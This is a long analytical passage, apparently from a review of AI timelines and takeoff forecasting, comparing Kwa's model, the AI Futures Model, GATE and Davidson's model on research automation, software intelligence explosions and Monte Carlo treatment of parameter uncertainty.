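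The gap has several possible explanations. The 5x could be a temporary burst, perhaps from the arrival of reasoning models. It could be an overestimate, since several published estimates are nearer 3x. Or the difficulty of finding improvements may grow more slowly than Kwa assumes. If β is 0.5 instead of 0.65, the steady rate is almost exactly 5x. The first explanation implies a slowdown soon, while the last implies faster progress for years.

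### The result, and what moves it

Kwa's median date for AI automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. In most simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Most of that increase comes from compute, which grows roughly a thousandfold over the period and by itself multiplies research output by more than 100 at mid-range settings.

The date depends most on β and v. Setting β at 0.9 moves the median to 2034. Slow automation alone delays the date beyond 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute. The balance between labour and compute matters less than one might expect, because both grow quickly as automation multiplies labour and companies keep buying chips. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

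That conclusion depends on the input series. Kwa uses "a wall" to mean that compute and staff growth slow around 2030 and companies find no new way to turn resources into better AI. The model already includes the slowdown but not the lack of new ways to use resources, since its equations have every extra chip keep contributing by the same formula.

### When can the loop accelerate by itself?

In Kwa's model, progress continues only if inputs keep growing. Many researchers ask instead whether progress could accelerate with a fixed stock of chips, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion.

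Suppose AI does all the research and S doubles. If software improvements make AI cheaper to run, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Let λ be the returns to research labour, so that doubling the researchers multiplies research output by 2^λ. Replacing R with a constant times S^λ in the equation for software gives:

growth rate of S = k · S^(λ − β)

The constant k depends on the stock of chips. As software improves, each doubling takes less time than the last if λ is greater than β, and more time if λ is smaller. Economists usually write the condition for faster doublings as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research effort.

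In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. This assumes that r stays constant and nothing else slows progress, although r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

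Kwa's mid-range values give nearly the same ratio if labour and compute grow together: 0.9 / 0.65 is 1.38, compared with 1.39 for 1.40 / 1.01. With compute fixed, only α counts, and the ratio falls to 0.33. Each doubling of software would then take about 36% longer than the last, even with AI doing all the research. The two models can therefore have nearly the same combined returns to research but imply opposite answers about whether an explosion occurs, because they attribute different shares of past progress to people and to the chips they used.

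### What the history of research suggests about r

In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated returns for several areas of software, including computer vision and computer chess, and found values around 1.25, which *GATE* adopted. GATE's software equation has the same form as Kwa's, but its input is yearly research spending instead of staff and compute. Its builders judged that the evidence constrains the ratio λ/β better than either parameter alone, so they set λ at 0.4 and chose a β of 0.32 to match. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the 2024 estimates as the most detailed to date, and treats them as a reason to prepare for an explosion but inconclusive evidence that one would occur.

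Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (one extends from 0.38 to 2.7), and two of the three include values below 1. Chan and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and use the averages in their example.

A serious weakness of these estimates is that researchers and compute increased together throughout the period. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting authors on published papers, so some gains from cheaper chips may look like gains from extra people. That would make r too high for a world with fixed compute. Other errors would make r too low, because most estimates leave out post-training and better tools, and treat a more capable AI as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one. If many mediocre researchers cannot replace one excellent researcher, the estimates understate the value of gains in capability.

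The historical estimates are also mostly about training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute it takes to run a finished model. Nobody knows whether returns are similar for training and running models.

A simpler estimate of r divides the log growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that both grow threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. If software efficiency instead grew 10x a year, Ho's best guess in 2026, r would be 2.1, and if it grew 2x, the bottom of Ho's range, r would be 0.63. The disputed rate of algorithmic progress therefore affects both the trend in these models and the estimate of whether that trend can accelerate.

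### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Kwa multiplies labour and compute together, an arrangement that economists call Cobb–Douglas. It sets no limit on what either can achieve: with enough researchers, any amount of progress is possible on today's chips. The AI Futures Model (AIFM) combines them in a way that allows a limit:

X = [a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X is the number of useful experiments the company completes. K is compute for experiments and N is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns, and a is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ sets how easily compute and coding labour can replace each other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. When ρ is negative, extra coding labour helps less and less, and X cannot rise above a ceiling set by compute.

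The AIFM's median for ρ is about −0.155, which is close to zero, but even a small difference from zero matters when labour becomes almost unlimited. Starting from K = N = 1, unlimited coding labour would raise X almost 90-fold if both inputs had equal weight, but only about twofold if compute had 90% of the weight. The AIFM's 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is also wide, from a factor of 2 to a factor of 201.

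Lifland told Kwa that he avoided Cobb–Douglas because it implies infinite progress if compute becomes infinite while labour stays the same. Kwa finds this less absurd than Lifland does, since with unlimited compute developers could try methods that would otherwise take billions of years. He adds that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he models, too little for the choice of function to matter much. One of the AIFM's builders agreed that Cobb–Douglas was reasonable for Kwa's model, but not for theirs, in which labour grows far more and AI eventually takes over all coding.

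In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this substitution using changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute at AI companies. If a company shifts its spending towards whichever input becomes cheaper, that input can probably replace some of the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The result depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that if they do, a software intelligence explosion is not possible. Compute is much less of an obstacle if researchers can learn what works from small experiments.

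Better algorithms do not remove the obstacle in this analysis, because two of their effects cancel out. They reduce the compute that experiments need, but they also increase the power of the frontier models that the experiments have to imitate. A company could test this directly by giving teams different, randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

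### Automation has to spread, and AI has to get cheaper to run

Research tasks may also partly substitute for one another. For example, plentiful automated data analysis might partly compensate for less careful choice of experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks multiplies total research labour by at most (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)). Amdahl's law is the case where σ is zero.

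| Share automated | σ = 0 (Kwa) | σ = 0.33 (AIFM, for coding) | σ = 0.61 (Tadepalli) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 2.8x | 5.9x |
| 90% | 10x | 32x | 370x |
| 99% | 100x | 1,000x | 130,000x |

These are upper limits, and a company with a fixed stock of chips may fall far short of them. Tadepalli (2026) shows in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a software explosion requires AI both to run on less compute and to learn to do more tasks. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that people still have to do eventually hold back research. If it only learns to do more tasks, the same chips have to cover more of them, and no task gets much AI labour.

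Suppose a 1% improvement in AI technology raises the work done per chip by η% and shrinks the share of tasks reserved for people by μ%. Progress accelerates if both of these hold:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

Each condition holds if its left side divided by its right side, which is called the return, exceeds 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 from efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 from capability (0.60 to 8.22). He derived the capability estimate by combining METR's time-horizon trend with the distribution of task lengths in AI research. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, and the return from efficiency is the lower of the two in 80%.

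Neither Kwa's model nor Tadepalli's ever reaches full automation. In Kwa's equations, once f is close to 1, a 1% rise in effective compute shrinks the human share by v%. With staff and chips fixed, progress accelerates only if αv > β. At mid-range settings αv is 0.07 and β is 0.65, so the return (αv/β) is about 0.11, a thirtieth of Tadepalli's figure for capability. The most favourable values in Kwa's ranges give an αv of 0.23 and a β of 0.3, so no draw from those ranges can produce an explosion.

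Much of the difference comes from what each model includes. Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 raises the return 2.6-fold compared with no substitution. Tadepalli also counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not the compute needed for experiments, whereas Kwa's model gives compute most of the weight. The 49% is therefore the chance that AI labour can replace human labour fast enough. It would be lower if Tadepalli had accounted for a shortage of chips for experiments.

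### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of the feedback loop as the product of three numbers: the return to research, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1.

This calculation assumes a return to research of 1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), every 1% gain in effective compute adds about 0.065 points, so the third number is 6.5 (0.065 divided by 0.01). The second number then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

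The best available data suggest that it does not. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose uplift was indistinguishable from zero. If Anthropic's staff now work four times as fast, each point added about 9% to their speed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and it covers only labour. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as Greenblatt assumes, overall research effort rises by about 5% a point.

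However, the threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. If algorithmic efficiency has grown 10x a year rather than 3x, with research inputs unchanged, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% figure. The average over 16 points may also hide a rising trend, since the latest models seem to have added more to productivity than earlier ones.

A feedback loop can also weaken after it starts. If AI improves only one of two necessary processes, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to include "growth spurts" that fade in this way.

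### The three stages of the AIFM

The AIFM uses the same software equation as Kwa but splits research into coding and research taste. Research effort is T · X, where T is the taste of the people or AIs who choose the experiments. A company with twice the taste learns twice as much from the same experiments.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The automated share of coding tasks follows an S-shaped curve in effective compute, but the curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so AI can do every coding task at a finite level of effective compute. At that level, an ordinary curve would reach only about 95%, and the tasks left to people would limit the speedup to 21x under Amdahl's law. The 105% ceiling removes this bottleneck. The model's builders think it unrealistic that people would remain better at some important coding task forever. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary.

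In the model, AI coders also keep getting more efficient at tasks they have already taken over, whereas Kwa assumes no further gains once a task is automated. The model then takes the square root of coding labour, so a hundredfold increase in parallel coders counts as a tenfold increase in speed.

In the second stage, from the Automated Coder (AC) to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), coding is no longer scarce, so progress depends on experiment compute and research taste. The builders assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher. As AI taste improves, AIs replace the people they surpass, and the company's taste is the average of everyone who remains. Gains are slow at first because AI begins by replacing the weakest researchers.

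In the third stage, AI does all the research and its taste keeps improving past the human range. The parameter m is the number of times taste doubles each time effective compute doubles. If compute is fixed and coding is no longer a constraint, progress accelerates when m > β, the same kind of condition as λ > β. Each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

Lifland's median values in December 2025 were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last. Doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, and a 27% increase in m would have made them shorter in the median case too. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast AI taste improves was 30% higher than Lifland's. That difference is large enough to change whether taste alone can drive an explosion in the model.

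There is little evidence on research taste. Lifland raised his estimate in August after seeing preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI systems for it. The model also has to extrapolate far beyond human ability. Kwa points out that, in the model, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as well, and he has no idea whether that is possible.

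### Training takes time

Until August 2026, the AIFM calculated effective compute by multiplying training compute by the latest software efficiency. A better algorithm therefore raised the AI's capability immediately, as if the company had already trained a new model with it. This made a large difference during a fast takeoff. If software efficiency doubled every two weeks, the AIFM raised capability at the same pace, even though training runs can take three months or more.

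The new version simulates the leading company's training runs, so an improvement takes effect only after the company has trained a model with it. This change lengthened takeoffs and made the fastest ones less likely. It also lets the builders test policies that limit training compute, because those policies can now slow the simulated training runs.

Companies can avoid part of the delay by improving an existing model through post-training, or by training more efficiently, which shortens the wait for any given capability. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much of the delay these methods could avoid. Halstead accounted for the remaining uncertainty with a manual adjustment, giving each simulation a 25% chance that takeoff would last at least six months.

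### Loops through hardware and the economy

Better AI also speeds up progress by earning money that companies spend on chips. Davidson's takeoff model and GATE include this effect, but Kwa's model and the AIFM take compute as given.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, splits AI research and the economy into tasks and estimates how much effective compute AI needs to perform each share of them. In the model, as AI takes over tasks, software and hardware research speeds up and investment rises. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The simulation's median time from AI that can do 20% of those tasks to AGI is three years. A later model by Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025),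 leaves out investment and compute growth to study only the loop in which better AI software speeds up software research.

GATE models economic feedback loops most fully. In it, people invest part of the extra output from automation in chips and research, which raises automation again. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops added 0.5, neither would sustain acceleration alone, but together they would. The economic loops are slower, because a large data centre takes about two years to build, so leaving them out matters less for forecasts of the next year or two than for forecasts of the 2030s.

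| Model | Parameters | Feedback included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's model | 8 | AI does research tasks, which improves software | 99% of AI research automated in 2032 |
| AIFM | 33 | AI writes code and chooses experiments, which improves software | AC between November 2027 and January 2030, depending on the forecaster (August 2026, after adjustments) |
| Davidson's takeoff model | Mainly the compute gap between partial and full automation, set at 10,000-fold | AI improves software and hardware and does other work; investment rises | Three years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
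| *GATE* | Returns to research, training requirements, limits on investment | AI raises output across the economy, which pays for more chips and research | AGI in 2034 at median settings |

The results measure different things, so the table cannot show which model is most optimistic. Davidson's three years, for instance, is the length of a transition that could begin at any date.

### Eight parameters or thirty-three?

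Kwa built his model, in about 15 hours, because he found the AIFM very complex. He argues that a larger model can be more accurate but is also harder to understand, more prone to overfitting and more sensitive to assumptions that few readers will notice. His model doesn't use time horizons but still gave a date in the early 2030s, which he took as a sign that the AIFM's conclusions are fairly robust.

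This agreement is only modest support because Kwa took his model's structure from earlier models, matched its compute series to the AIFM's after 2030, and chose parameter ranges partly from other timelines models and partly by asking people informally. He would like to test the model on data from before 2026, but AI automated so little research before 2025 that the test would provide almost no evidence about the feedback loop.

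The AIFM's builders argue for detail on the grounds that adding it changed their forecasts. Their April 2025 model had no separate input for experiment compute, and including one moved the forecast date of the superhuman coder about a year later. Correcting how they treated diminishing returns and early automation added about two more years. A simpler model would have been easier to check, but it would have left out parts that turned out to matter. Modeling takeoff also requires detail, since a model that does not separate research taste from coding cannot describe a period when coding is abundant and taste is scarce. Kwa accepts this and limits his model to the time before that period.

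One of the builders also thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability that AI would automate 99% of research before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was less certain than the model implied, but argued that data on uplift could already rule out some late dates. Under Amdahl's law, an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 means that AI could do 37.5% of the work. If the share was at most 20% a year earlier, automation must be rising steeply.

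However, the forecast from this argument is sensitive to the uplift estimate. Continuing that rise along an S-shaped curve, with effective compute growing steadily, gives 99% automation in late 2031. The builder then told Kwa that the AIFM's median uplift was actually 1.8, which the website had not shown. With 1.8, the same calculation gives early 2030. This correction is small compared with the disagreement between uplift studies, yet it makes the date more than a year and a half earlier, so replacing time horizons with uplift does not yet make the forecast precise.

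Kwa's model is probably enough to forecast when AI will be able to do nearly all AI research. Most of the uncertainty in its forecast comes from β and v, and the AIFM's extra parameters do little to help estimate either. What happens afterwards depends on experiment compute and research taste, so the AIFM is the better tool for that period, even though it has the least data there. Testing whether AI systems pick better experiments than people do would improve the AIFM more than adding a thirty-fourth parameter.

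## How is uncertainty about the parameters carried into the forecast?

Almost every parameter so far has a range instead of a known value. Running a model once, with every parameter at its median, gives a single date but doesn't show how far off that date might be. Monte Carlo simulation turns the ranges into a spread of dates. The three-parameter uplift model is small enough to show every step.

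### From ranges to percentiles

The forecaster starts with a range for each parameter. Current coding uplift might be between 1.2, the top of the range in METR's second trial, and 4, the average in Anthropic's survey. Uplift minus one might double every 3.5 to 7 months, and the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder (AC) might be 10 to 40.

The forecaster then decides how likely each value within a range is. Suppose every doubling is equally likely, so that present uplift has the same chance of lying between 1.2 and 1.4, where uplift minus one doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, as between 2 and 3. A computer draws one value for each parameter, calculates the date, and starts again with new draws. Five runs might look like this:

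| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Months to AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 months | 15 | 29 |
| 2.6 | 4 months | 30 | 17 |
| 1.3 | 5.5 months | 25 | 35 |
| 3.2 | 4.5 months | 12 | 10 |
| 1.9 | 5 months | 22 | 23 |

After 10,000 runs, the forecaster sorts the results from earliest to latest. The 1,000th is the 10th percentile, the 5,000th is the median and the 9,000th is the 90th percentile. Here these are about 13, 22 and 35 months. Counted from August 2026, they give a median of June 2028 and an 80% interval from September 2027 to mid-2029.

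AC arrives in about five and a half months if every parameter takes its most favourable value, and in 53 months if every parameter takes its least favourable. But about 99% of runs fall between 8 and 45 months, because an extreme result occurs only when all three parameters are very favourable or all three are very unfavourable. The chance that three independent draws all land in the most favourable tenth of their ranges is one in a thousand. Usually the draws partly cancel out, as when a low present uplift comes with a short doubling time.

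With 10,000 runs, random sampling error moves the 10th percentile by only about a week. More runs would reduce that error, but they cannot correct a badly chosen parameter range.

### What the choice of distribution does

Two forecasters who agree on a parameter's range can still get different dates if they distribute probability differently within it. Treating every value of present uplift between 1.2 and 4 as equally likely, instead of every doubling, raises the middle value from about 1.8 to 2.6. With the other two parameters at their middle values, AC then arrives in 18 months instead of 23.

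Forecasters usually prefer to think in multiples when a quantity could plausibly vary several-fold. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that fully automating AI research would at first speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. That median is the midpoint in multiples, four times the low end and a quarter of the high end. If a simulation instead drew all values between 2 and 32 with equal likelihood, the median speedup would be 17, about twice as large.

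The forecast also depends on whether parameters can take values outside their stated ranges. Kwa's model for METR uses triangular distributions, in which the probability peaks inside the range and falls to zero at both ends, so no run uses a value outside it. If the forecaster in the uplift example instead treats each range as an 80% interval and gives it bell-shaped tails on a logarithmic scale, the 80% interval for AC widens from 13–35 months to about 11–38 months.

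Publishing results for more than one distribution can show how much the choice of distribution matters. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website for Davidson's takeoff model, has a summary of 10,000 runs. It also has a second summary that differs only in its distribution for the compute needed to automate all tasks, the model's most speculative input.

### Parameters that should move together

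The uplift example draws each parameter independently, which is hard to justify for present uplift and its doubling time. AI coding tools gave little uplift in early 2025, so if uplift is already 4, it must have grown fast and its doubling time is probably short. If uplift is only 1.2, growth has probably been slow. Independent draws often combine a high present uplift with slow growth, which does not fit that history.

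The forecast widens if high uplift tends to come with fast growth, because both bring AC forward. In the extreme case, where the highest uplift always comes with the shortest doubling time, the 80% interval widens from 13–35 months to about 11–40 months. A forecast could narrow instead if one parameter tends to bring AC forward when another delays it.

The AI Futures Model (AIFM) links how fast AI improves at coding to how fast it improves at research taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that, with Lifland's parameters, 17% of all simulations had a very fast feedback loop from research taste alone, in which each doubling of research speed took no more than about 70% as long as the one before. The share was 35% among simulations that reached the superhuman coder in 2027. Part of the difference comes from parameters that speed up progress both before and after that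 milestone, and the rest comes from the link. Without the link, the model would give a lower probability to AI that arrives early and then improves very fast, the case that leaves the least time to prepare.

Kokotajlo was not sure that early arrival should be linked to a fast takeoff. He suggested that if AI research takes longer to automate, companies will have accumulated far more compute by then, so the takeoff could be extremely fast.

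### Why a judged range is not a confidence interval

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is an example, and it would shrink if METR ran more long tasks. The range of 10 to 40 for uplift at Automated Coder (AC) is someone's belief. Nobody has observed an AC, so there is no sample to estimate the uplift from, and collecting more opinions would not necessarily bring the range closer to the truth.

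Kwa calls his parameter assumptions "basically educated guesses". For 1/v, which measures how slowly gains in capability lead to automation, he used a range of 1.5 to 4.2 but noted that David Rein, a researcher at METR, preferred 2.1 to 4.2. With Rein's low end, going from 50% to 73% automation takes at least 8 times as much effective compute, instead of at least 4.5 times, and no dataset shows which range is right.

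Ranges that different groups set by judgment may also not overlap. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares Epoch AI's inputs for an earlier timelines model with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest among subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). The table gives each group's range for yearly growth and the model's median date for transformative AI.

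| Source of inputs | Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in spending per year | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.2x to 5.6x | 34% to 91% | 2036 |
| Experts | 1.4x to 1.7x | 6% to 20% | 2052 |
| Superforecasters | 1.2x to 1.6x | 6% to 11% | 2065 |

Epoch AI's ranges are 80% intervals and the others are 90% intervals, so each group considered values outside its range unlikely. Yet for both inputs, Epoch AI's whole range lies above the other two. The medians differ by 29 years even though the equations were the same. A Monte Carlo simulation run with any one group's ranges would have left out most of that disagreement.

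### Which parameters matter most

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when one parameter changes. The simplest version keeps the other parameters at their medians. Starting from Kokotajlo's medians for the uplift model, which give 21 months, the ranges above have these effects:

| Parameter | Months at the favourable end | Months at the unfavourable end |
|---|---|---|
| Present uplift (4x or 1.2x) | 13 | 33 |
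| Doubling time (3.5 or 7 months) | 15 | 30 |
| Uplift at AC (10x or 40x) | 16 | 26 |

A better measurement of present uplift would therefore narrow this forecast most. That ranking depends on the width of each parameter's range as well as on the formula. If a good experiment narrowed the range for present uplift to between 1.8 and 2.2, present uplift would become the least important of the three parameters.

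In the December 2025 version of the AIFM, the date of AC was most sensitive to whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, which by itself could move AC from 2028 to 2049. The current doubling time and the horizon required for AC had the next largest effects. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo revised both in April 2026 and that his median shifted earlier by more than a year. With the uplift anchor, the forecaster instead supplies the present uplift and its doubling time, and the full model calculates how capable an AC must be.

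In the period after AC, the most important parameter is how fast AI's research taste improves with effective compute. According to Kwa's notes on the builders' analysis, several others can also make the time from AC to superintelligence longer than six and a half years, including the rate of software progress in 2024, the slowdown from having a tenth of the experiment compute, and the speed of research with unlimited coding labour. The last matters mostly because its range is so wide.

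A sensitivity test can show that a parameter matters without showing why. Kwa noticed that making time-horizon doublings harder also lengthened takeoff, from 2.7 years to more than four, although the time horizon is supposed to affect only the period before AC. One of the builders tested this by lengthening the current doubling time instead, so that AC was delayed to the same date, and takeoff took just as long, a little over four years. The builder concluded that the delay itself was probably responsible, because compute grows more slowly in the 2040s, though there could also be a smaller direct effect.

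Changing one parameter at a time can also miss the effect of changing several together. In Kwa's model, a high β or fairly slow automation alone leaves the median date for 99% automation before 2036, but the two together can push it later.

### Combining the anchors

Since August 2026, each forecaster has given the uplift, time-horizon and revenue anchors a weight. The AIFM combines the anchors' simulations in a weighted mixture, where each anchor's weight is its share of the final distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives the anchors weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the chance of AC by 2029 is 70%, 40% and 50% in their respective simulations. The combined chance is 0.5 × 70% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% = 57%.

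A mixture preserves disagreement between the anchors. If one anchor pointed to 2028 and another to 2036, the mixture would have a peak at each date. Averaging the dates would give 2032, which neither anchor supports.

Kokotajlo gave the uplift anchor a weight of almost exactly half, according to figures from the model's website that a reader quoted in a comment on the AI Futures Project's August update. Using that anchor alone, his 80% interval for AC ran from November 2026 to May 2031, with a median of October 2027. The time horizon kept some weight because it is easier to measure than uplift and more directly related to coding than revenue is.

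The weights are also judgements, because forecasters can test how well each anchor predicts next year's capabilities but can't yet test how well it predicts the arrival of an AC.

### How the forecasters depart from the model

The AI Futures Project's forecasters treat the simulated distribution as a starting point. Lifland and colleagues published these forecasts for AC in August 2026, after adjustment:

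| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early ends of the three ranges are five months apart, and the late ends are 40 years apart. The three mostly agree that AC could come very soon, but disagree about how likely AI progress is to stall.

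Kokotajlo stayed closest to the model. He became slightly more confident because the three anchors agreed, and he moved his forecast one month earlier because of a separate calculation. He estimated that real progress was about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the progress that the scenario places between April 2025 and the start of 2027 would take 28 months instead of 21, which puts AC in mid-2027.

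Lifland made his forecast later than the model's for two reasons. First, the model assumes that training data improve in proportion to algorithms, and he guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines, at least where companies cannot fully rely on AI-generated data. Second, he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes. The April 2025 model had put the superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland had chosen 2030 and later thought his date looked better. He made a smaller allowance for such mistakes this time because the new model had been tested more.

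An unknown mistake could make a forecast too late as easily as too early. A simple model leaves out steps that a real project has to complete, which is some reason to expect delays. But Lifland supports this with only one earlier model, and METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled was evidence of an error in the other direction.

Halstead thought the simulated distribution was too confident, so he cut the chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, according to the AI Futures Project. He saw some reasons for earlier dates. He expected more spending on data centres than the model's input series assumed, and in early results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But he also thought AI's unreliable reasoning and imperfect alignment might eventually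 limit uplift even as its technical skill kept growing, and he wanted to allow for unknown problems.

Halstead reweighted the simulations to match his revised distribution for AC, so that his adjustment carried through to later milestones. A run with AC before 2030 counts about six-sevenths as much as before, and a run with AC after 2035 counts about twice as much. He also allowed for AI speeding up chip production, which the model omits. For each run, the time from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI was equally likely to have no limit, a ten-year limit, a five-year limit or a two-year limit. This halves the chance that the transition takes more than five years.

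These adjustments are less precise than the simulation, but readers can see how large they are. In December 2025, Lifland's adjustment moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, adding uncertainty almost entirely at the late end of the forecast.

### Errors in the equations

Monte Carlo simulation varies the parameters between runs but keeps the equations the same, so it covers only uncertainty about the parameters. An error in an equation is repeated in all 10,000 runs. Forecasters call uncertainty about the equations structural uncertainty.

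In the uplift example, AC arrives in every run, and no run takes longer than 53 months. The model therefore gives AC no chance of arriving after January 2031, while Lifland's final forecast gives it a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. No values within the three ranges could produce a date that late. Producing one requires a different equation, such as one in which uplift levels off before reaching the threshold.

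The replacement of the April 2025 model shows how large structural errors can be. With Lifland's median parameters, the old time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the AIFM predicted one in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of those five years to new parameter estimates and input series, and the other three to changes in how the model represented research, including the correction of a bug. The old model's 80% interval, from 2025 to 2039, included the new date, but its width came from guesses about parameters and didn't account for possible errors in the equations.

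Modellers can turn some structural questions into parameters. One parameter in the AIFM sets whether the time-horizon trend is exponential, faster than exponential or slower, so simulations can sample all three shapes. Mixing anchors similarly covers several ways to set the requirement for AC. Both methods cover only the possibilities that modellers have written into the model, so the forecaster's adjustment has to account for the rest.

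Structural errors also have more time to build up in long projections. The AIFM's simulations run into the 2050s and beyond, but its builders' rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's time-horizon data begin in 2019, so by that rule the trend would support projecting several years ahead, but not several decades.

A simulation's percentages are reliable only if its equations are roughly right. Kokotajlo's simulations had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that METR's estimates later implied. Either something unlikely had happened or the model was wrong, and the simulation cannot be used to determine which. Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the parameters and the equations but reached no firm conclusion.

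### As fast as is technically feasible

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The project's earlier supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. Small differences between their earlier and later dates may therefore reflect a change in what they were forecasting. FutureSearch's 2025 forecast, which added time for possible government action, is not directly comparable either.

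Halstead gives AC a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 if nobody slows development down. To get the overall chance, a reader also has to estimate how likely a slowdown is. If there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay AC past that date, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60% = 45%. The project's forecasters chose the conditional forecast because they thought it more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown is. It suits a government that is deciding whether to intervene, since it describes what would happen without intervention.

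The condition makes the forecasts harder to check. If governments restrict training and AC has not arrived by 2035, nobody will know whether the forecast was too early. The wording affects which slowdowns count. The November 2026 update assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so its forecast would still apply if investment fell, because lenders who stop financing data centres are not trying to slow AI down. Under the August wording, a forecaster could argue that the fall in investment had stopped development from going as fast as was technically feasible, and that the forecast no longer applied.

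## What should forecasters do when a measurement contradicts the model?

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier and felt somewhat more confident in them, because its model and evidence had improved. Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold speedup. Even Kokotajlo's simulations, the project's most aggressive, had given that less than a 4% chance.

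Forecasters can respond to a measurement that contradicts the model in three ways. They can keep the equations and change the parameters, as the AI Futures Project did in April 2026 when it shortened its doubling time for time horizons. They can keep the equations and the parameter ranges but discard every simulated path that does not match the measurement. The third option is to change the equations.

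Forecasters can change a parameter quickly, but one measurement rarely determines which parameter to change. If software normally supplies half of overall progress, a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress requires software to improve 2.4 times as fast as usual. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on research labour, labour uplift must then be about 4.9. If uplift is instead 2.5, as Kwa estimated from merged code, the exponent must be about 0.96. Both settings fit the measurement, but the first means that AI helps researchers more than the modeller thought. The second means that research hardly depends on compute, which would make a software intelligence explosion much more likely.

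Discarding simulations that contradict the measurement avoids that choice, because the remaining ones contain whatever combinations of parameters fit. If the equations are wrong, the modeller should replace them, but first has to find the error. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published a revision that relied on filtered simulations and several simple extrapolations. They wanted to publish quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

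### The date from each method

The revision mainly forecasts the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

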